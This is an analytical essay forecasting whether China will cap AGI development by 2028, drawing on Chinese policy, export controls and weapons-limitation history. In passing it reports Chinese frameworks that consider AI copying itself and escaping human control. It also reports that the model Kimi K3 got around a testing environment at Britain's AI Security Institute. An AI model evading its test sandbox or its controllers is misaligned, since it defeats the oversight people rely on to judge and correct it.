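In late 2024 Tegmark told CNBC that the competition to build AGI first was a "suicide race", because companies were much closer to building such a system than to knowing how to control it, according to Newsio's *China's AI balancing act*. He argued that the United States does not need to talk China out of AGI, because the Chinese government wants to stay in control and would have a reason to hold back even if the United States did not exist. He expected both governments to impose safety standards on their own companies to protect themselves, and then to press everyone else into a moratorium. He gave CNBC no date for any of this. He made a similar prediction about safety standards at a conference in Lisbon, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI* (2024).

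Tegmark's evidence was a story he had heard from Elon Musk. In early 2023, Musk had told senior Chinese officials that if anyone built AGI, the Communist Party would lose control of China to a superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything. Some of the officials had apparently never considered this. Less than a month later, Tegmark said, China issued its first AI regulations.

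China was already regulating AI when Elon Musk gave his warning. By Musk's own account, which Butts reports in *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’*, he gave it during a three-day visit at the end of May 2023. The Chinese internet regulator had published its draft rules for generative AI on 11 April, seven weeks before he arrived, and it published the final rules about six weeks after he left. Chinese companies have also had to give the government details of their recommendation algorithms since 2022, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). The 2023 rules dealt mainly with political content and data, and the final version was looser than the draft, so it is hard to see what effect, if any, Musk's warning had on them.

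Musk told two members of Congress that the warning had "resonated" and that China was willing to cooperate on AI, but he acknowledged having "some vested interests" in the country, where Tesla has a large factory. One of the two, Mike Gallagher, doubted that Beijing would slow down and expected Xi Jinping to use AI for "total tech totalitarian control", according to TechSpot.

Tegmark could still be right without the story, because his argument requires only a ruler who values control and understands the danger. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, whom CNBC also interviewed, made the opposite forecast. She expected China to try to dominate AGI while limiting what the technology could do at home. She would not count on fear to hold Beijing back, because similar predictions about the internet "all proved to be false". That goes a little too far, since North Korea did keep the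 internet from its public, but her forecast fits China's selective adoption of websites and chatbots.

### Whether China is racing

In 2024 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gave indifference as a different reason for thinking China would not build AGI first. Gwern's source was a podcast by the physicist Steve Hsu, who had just visited Beijing. In a comment reproduced in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024), Gwern described Chinese science as good at following up other people's discoveries but averse to daring ones. By this account, nobody there wanted to spend a billion dollars on a single training run without explicit backing from the top, and officials felt a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up within a few years if anything important happened. Gwern concluded, "There is no Chinese Manhattan Project. There is no race."

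A transcript found by a reader shows that Hsu had actually described national plans to build data centres and produce the chips for them. Hsu said that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI, and that government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier. Chinese officials seem to have been confident because they had plans, and Gwern mistook their confidence for apathy.

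In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern expects that if America built AGI first and had a lead of a year or two, Xi would see his mistake, declare a national emergency and start a crash programme. If so, Chinese restraint would end as soon as someone else showed that AGI was possible. A later blog post, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, similarly describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China catches up in chips and relies on its strength in applying AI. China would still get AGI under this strategy, but later.

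By mid-2025, strong Chinese models had made many of these statements look wrong. On LessWrong, a forum for people who worry about AI, someone collected predictions by Eva_B, Gwern and others and asked why nobody had admitted to being wrong. One commenter replied that the main premises still held, since China was short of computing power and the party still valued stability. Another said that a government can want excellent language models without believing in AGI. A third, whose 2023 remark was on the list, said he had changed his mind as the situation changed.

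The most useful reply came from Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist. He had criticised a commission of the US Congress for recommending a crash programme to build AGI. One of its members said that China was "racing towards AGI", but Lovely found no evidence for this in the commission's 793-page report. When a critic asked what would change his mind, he said that a government race would probably involve some dramatic step, such as concentrating large amounts of computing power in state-owned or state-funded projects. He cited the scenario *AI 2027*, in which one state-backed group controls almost half of China's AI computing power, and asked the critic to suggest thresholds. The critic suggested none and said that China had caught up whether or not anyone called it a race.

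Lovely's test is good because outsiders could check the result, but it measures only whether the state is racing to build AGI. A government can decline to run a Manhattan Project and still let its companies build AGI. The forecast of restraint would come true only if the government stopped them.

### Money and plans

Chinese policy encourages the use of AI more than the pursuit of AGI. In August 2025 the State Council told ministries and provinces, in its "AI Plus" programme, to spread AI across science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The targets are for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The introduction to Di's essay *China's AI Strategy* contrasts this practical approach with America's "messianic pursuit of superintelligence". The Council on Foreign Relations, an American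 think tank, says China may be concentrating on the physical economy "by choice or by necessity". China is short of the best chips, which gives it a good reason to say that the largest models are not the goal.

China's spending suggests that it is not holding back on AI. According to DW, forecasters expected the Chinese state and private companies to spend nearly $100 billion on AI in 2025. That is a large sum, though China was still outspent by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which together made well over $300 billion of capital investments that year, much of it in data centres.

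Chinese companies now openly aim for AGI. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that Alibaba publicly adopted AGI and superintelligence as goals in autumn 2025. According to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Eva_B's claim that China had no interest in competing on AGI is therefore wrong about the companies. The claim was doubtful even about the party, since the Politburo had called for attention to general AI in April 2023, within weeks of Eva_B's essay.

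There is no public sign of a central state project that would meet Lovely's test. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu train their own models and compete with one another. Moonshot has relied on chips in data centres abroad, which it would hardly need if the state were pooling the country's supply for it. In early 2025 the central government set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), which spreads money among companies. A secret project could exist, but one large enough to matter would need many scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so it would be hard to hide for long.

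### Official language on losing control

Chinese officials talk more each year about AI escaping human control. In September 2024 the cyberspace regulator oversaw a safety framework whose drafters would not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. A year later the regulator added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* notes that China's 2025 national emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

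In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing AI development, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

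Other officials have used the same danger as a reason to go faster. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named the security of the political regime among six risks from AI. Tegmark's forecast depends on this fear. But according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026), Beijing dismissed American calls to slow down at the same time, and the state newspaper Global Times attacked such calls from the American company Anthropic as a "Cold War" tactic. Chen also warned that advanced American models threatened China's critical infrastructure, which is a reason for China to have equally good models to defend it.

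In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one of the country's leading advocates of caution, describes AGI as an information-processing tool with broad prospects, but superintelligence as something like a living being whose thoughts people might not understand. A government that accepted this distinction could promote AGI and still hold back from superintelligence. But nobody knows how to tell in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, so they may not expect to face that choice.

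### Rules and export controls

A government that meant to stop short of artificial general intelligence would have to put the warnings into binding rules, and China's rules so far cover other things. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told The Star that California requires companies to plan for AI that exceeds human control, whereas China's rules concentrate on information and data protection. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which act with less supervision than a chatbot. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines are based on the assumption that companies will keep making more capable agents.

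On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science proposed the nearest thing to an official definition of frontier AI. Their draft adds 40 technologies to China's list of export controls, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The journalist Rong Zhihui, in a Chinese article of that month (*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*), explains that a company would need permission to transfer the core technology of a large model abroad if the model met any one of three tests:

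- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations (individual steps of arithmetic)
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten

Rong lists three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so open-weight versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max could still leave the country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that people abroad could also keep using restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

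These rules would restrict selling a powerful model's technology abroad but leave companies free to build one. Rong traces them partly to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. Beijing blocked the deal in April 2026. The government treats such technology as a national asset that it could lose to other countries, which is close to the opposite of wanting less of it. But officials have now written down a threshold for computing power, and they could quickly copy it into a domestic rule.

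### The Gulf and Russia

The Gulf monarchies are using their wealth to try to reach the frontier of AI. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and state-linked companies there have invested in OpenAI and are building a huge data-centre campus with it in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Humain, in 2025. Neither government has shown much worry about losing control to AI. Both depend on American chips that need US export licences, so Washington can limit their progress whatever their rulers want.

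Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Russian companies such as Sberbank and Yandex make their own chatbots, but sanctions and a shortage of chips keep them well behind. If Russia has not built AGI by 2030, its inability to do so will be enough to explain why, and Tegmark could not cite the result as evidence of fear.

### Whether AGI is different

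Forecasters who have learned from the history of the internet will expect every government that can build AGI to do so. But they might be relying on a bad analogy, as forecasters did after 1989.

In earlier cases the danger came from the people using the technology, and the usual methods of selective adoption, such as licences, filters and company liability, were all designed for human opponents. Watching the users does not help if an AI system pursues its own goals and plans better than its guards. A dictator may also be more vulnerable to such a system than an elected government, as Harari argued.

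Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which a ruler weighs extra output against his hold on power, shows how much this matters. Suppose he has a 90 percent chance of keeping power without AGI, and AGI would double output. He builds it if he thinks his chance would stay above 45 percent (half of 90). If AGI multiplied output by ten, the threshold would fall to 9 percent. A ruler who cares about power alone would build it only if he thought his chance would be at least 90 percent. Tegmark's forecast assumes a ruler close to this last type.

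But the ruler also has rivals. Suppose that his chance of surviving falls from 90 to 45 percent if America has AGI and China does not. Then even a ruler who cares only about power should build AGI if his chance of surviving with it is above 45 percent. Tegmark said that China would have a reason to hold back even if the United States did not exist. That is true, but the reason is weaker when the United States does exist, because holding back alone protects a ruler from his own AI but not from anybody else's. If nobody can control such systems, an American one could overthrow him just as a Chinese one could. He would have given up the benefits and kept much of the danger, so he has much more reason to want a joint limit than to adopt one alone.

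There is some historical evidence on both sides. Governments have accepted limits on weapons, sometimes partly because the weapons endangered their owners. Richard Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for Moscow, partly because germs are hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them. Three years later the two countries and many others signed a treaty banning such weapons, but the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. China kept its nuclear arsenal at a few hundred warheads or fewer for half a century, though it could have afforded more, and began expanding it rapidly only around 2020.

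AGI differs from these weapons because it would also be the most valuable commercial product ever made. Biological weapons earned nobody any money, so a state could give them up without harming its industry. AI also improves gradually, with no single point at which a state must decide whether to continue. As ministries and companies come to depend on each new model, refusing the next one becomes harder. The Taliban ran into this difficulty with fibre-optic cables, and the targets in China's AI Plus programme would deliberately make the country similarly dependent on AI.

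A government might therefore build AGI and confine it. Addison, in *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, objects that a confined superintelligence would lose to an unconfined one built by another country, so Beijing would in effect hand victory to the runner-up. If that is right, the government would face the dictator's dilemma again, this time over how much freedom to give a machine rather than its citizens. But it would probably loosen the restrictions little by little under pressure from rivals rather than give up AGI.

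On balance, the special danger of AGI makes a limit more likely than it was for the internet, but the rest of the argument suggests that both countries would adopt it together. They have taken some steps in that direction. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When they met again in November, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, the American treasury secretary told CNBC (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump said that they would "do some joint guardrails". But that week he also rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*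 (2026), and China risks little by sounding cooperative as long as Washington refuses.

### A forecast with a date

The restraint forecast becomes testable if one asks the following: *Will China, without a matching American commitment, bind its developers to a capability or compute ceiling by the end of 2028?*

The answer is yes if, on 31 December 2028, China forbids developers on the mainland to train or run general AI models above a stated level of computing power or ability, and the United States has no comparable binding limit on its own developers. The Chinese ban must be in a published law, regulation or order from a central state or party body. Export controls, political tests for public chatbots, voluntary pledges and bans on particular uses do not count. A permit system counts only if the authorities refuse every permit for models above the threshold.

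This leaves out private instructions, which Chinese regulators often give to companies. Some informal restraint is more likely than a published ceiling, but nobody could check whether a forecast of it was right.

The base rate depends on the comparison, and one option is China's own record. In the four two-year periods from 2018 to 2025, China set no ceiling on AI capability. A standard rule for events that have not happened in *n* trials puts the chance in the next trial at 1 / (*n* + 2), which here is 17 percent. That is too high, because four trials are very few and for most of that time the models were too weak to need a ceiling.

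The other approach counts unilateral limits on dangerous weapons. Four stand out:

- the Soviet halt to nuclear tests in 1958, which lasted about six months
- Nixon's decision on biological weapons in 1969
- Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests in 1985, which ended in 1987 because America kept testing
- George H. W. Bush's withdrawal of most short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, before Gorbachev answered in kind

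Three powers (America, the Soviet Union or Russia, and China), three kinds of weapon (nuclear, chemical and biological) and 40 two-year periods since 1945 make 360 opportunities. Four cases in 360 is about 1 percent, and doubling the count to allow for forgotten cases gives about 2 percent. A reasonable starting estimate is 4 percent, which is between the results of the two approaches but closer to the one based on weapons.

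All the numbers that follow are illustrative judgements. Each feature adjusts the estimate by multiplying the *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 4 percent means odds of 4 to 96, or 1 to 24.

| Feature | Odds multiplied by | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The danger comes from the system itself, and party outlets have begun to say so | 2 | 8% |
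| The state already licenses public chatbots and has drafted a compute threshold for exports | 1.5 | 11% |
| Chinese companies trail American ones, and Beijing wants them to catch up | 0.4 | 5% |
| AI promises large economic gains, and officials believe they can control it without a ceiling | 0.5 | 2.4% |
| Beijing rejected calls to slow down in September 2026 | 0.8 | 2% |

The third multiplier could be lower still, but rivalry was already present in the weapons cases, so lowering it further would count rivalry twice. China's past behaviour also offers some support for the multiplier. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras and finds that the party reasserts control when it feels strong and loosens it when it feels technologically vulnerable. The party felt vulnerable when it softened the chatbot rules in 2023, and new American chip restrictions would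 tend to keep it feeling that way.

A serious accident could make China more likely to stop short of artificial general intelligence, so it needs its own estimate. In August 2026 Kimi K3 got around a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, with no known damage. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance that an AI system does grave harm in China by the end of 2028, and that such an accident would multiply the odds of stopping by five. The probability of stopping would be 9 percent after an accident and 2 percent without one. The weighted average is 0.15 × 9 + 0.85 × 2, or about 3 percent.

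**The four outcomes.** The same scale that fits copiers and chatbots also fits frontier AI in China at the end of 2028.

| Outcome | What it would mean | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted freely | China drops its licensing and safety tests for the strongest models | 2% |
| Adopted with controls | China restricts content, uses and exports, but sets no ceiling | 91% |
| Held back | China sets a ceiling, either alone (2.5%) or together with America (4%) | 6.5% |
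| Refused | China alone bans the development of frontier AI outright | 0.5% |

The chance of a yes is again 3 percent, the sum of 2.5 percent for a ceiling that China sets alone and 0.5 percent for an outright ban.

**How the answer moves.** The result is more sensitive to some assumptions than to others.

| Changed assumption | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|
| Start from the weapons record (1%) | 1% |
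| Start from China's own record (17%) | 12% |
| Party warnings multiply the odds by 4 instead of 2 | 6% |
| Chinese companies draw level with American ones, so catching up no longer matters | 7% |
| Both of the last two | 13% |
| A grave accident happens | 9% |
| A joint ceiling with America also counts as a yes | 7% |
| The deadline is the end of 2036 and the yearly risk stays the same | 14% |

None of these changes makes a unilateral ceiling likely by the end of 2028, but several make it too likely to ignore. The 2036 figure is the least reliable, because by then the systems may be so powerful that the risk is very different from today's. Tegmark might reasonably reply that his forecast was about that later period.

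A forecaster who gives a 3 percent chance that authoritarian governments will stop short of artificial general intelligence gets a Brier score of 0.0009 if they don't and 0.94 if they do. That heavy penalty for overconfidence is a good reason not to forecast 0 percent, however often people have wrongly predicted that such governments would shun a technology.

**What to watch.** The best indicators are decisions that would cost the Chinese government something.

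- *A domestic threshold.* If the compute threshold from the export draft reappeared in a rule for developers at home, the probability should at least triple. A Chinese diplomat said in August 2026 that the country was speeding up research into a broader AI law, which is the obvious place for it.
- *A cancelled model.* An official order to abandon a strong model because it might escape control, and not because of its political answers, would be the clearest sign that the fear is real.
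- *Large new models.* Each Chinese model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and released with official approval lowers the probability slightly.
- *A central project.* If the state gathered, say, a quarter of the country's AI chips into one programme, it would be racing by Lovely's test. The chance of a ceiling should then fall to 1 percent or less.
- *The response to an accident.* Punishing the company and patching the system would follow the pattern of iFlytek's study tablet. Limits on training would break it.
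- *Idle chips.* If Chinese companies got all the chips they wanted and still stopped training larger models, the shortage could no longer explain the pause.
- *An American law.* A binding limit in the United States would make a Chinese one much more likely, but the question would then resolve as no, since China would not be acting alone.
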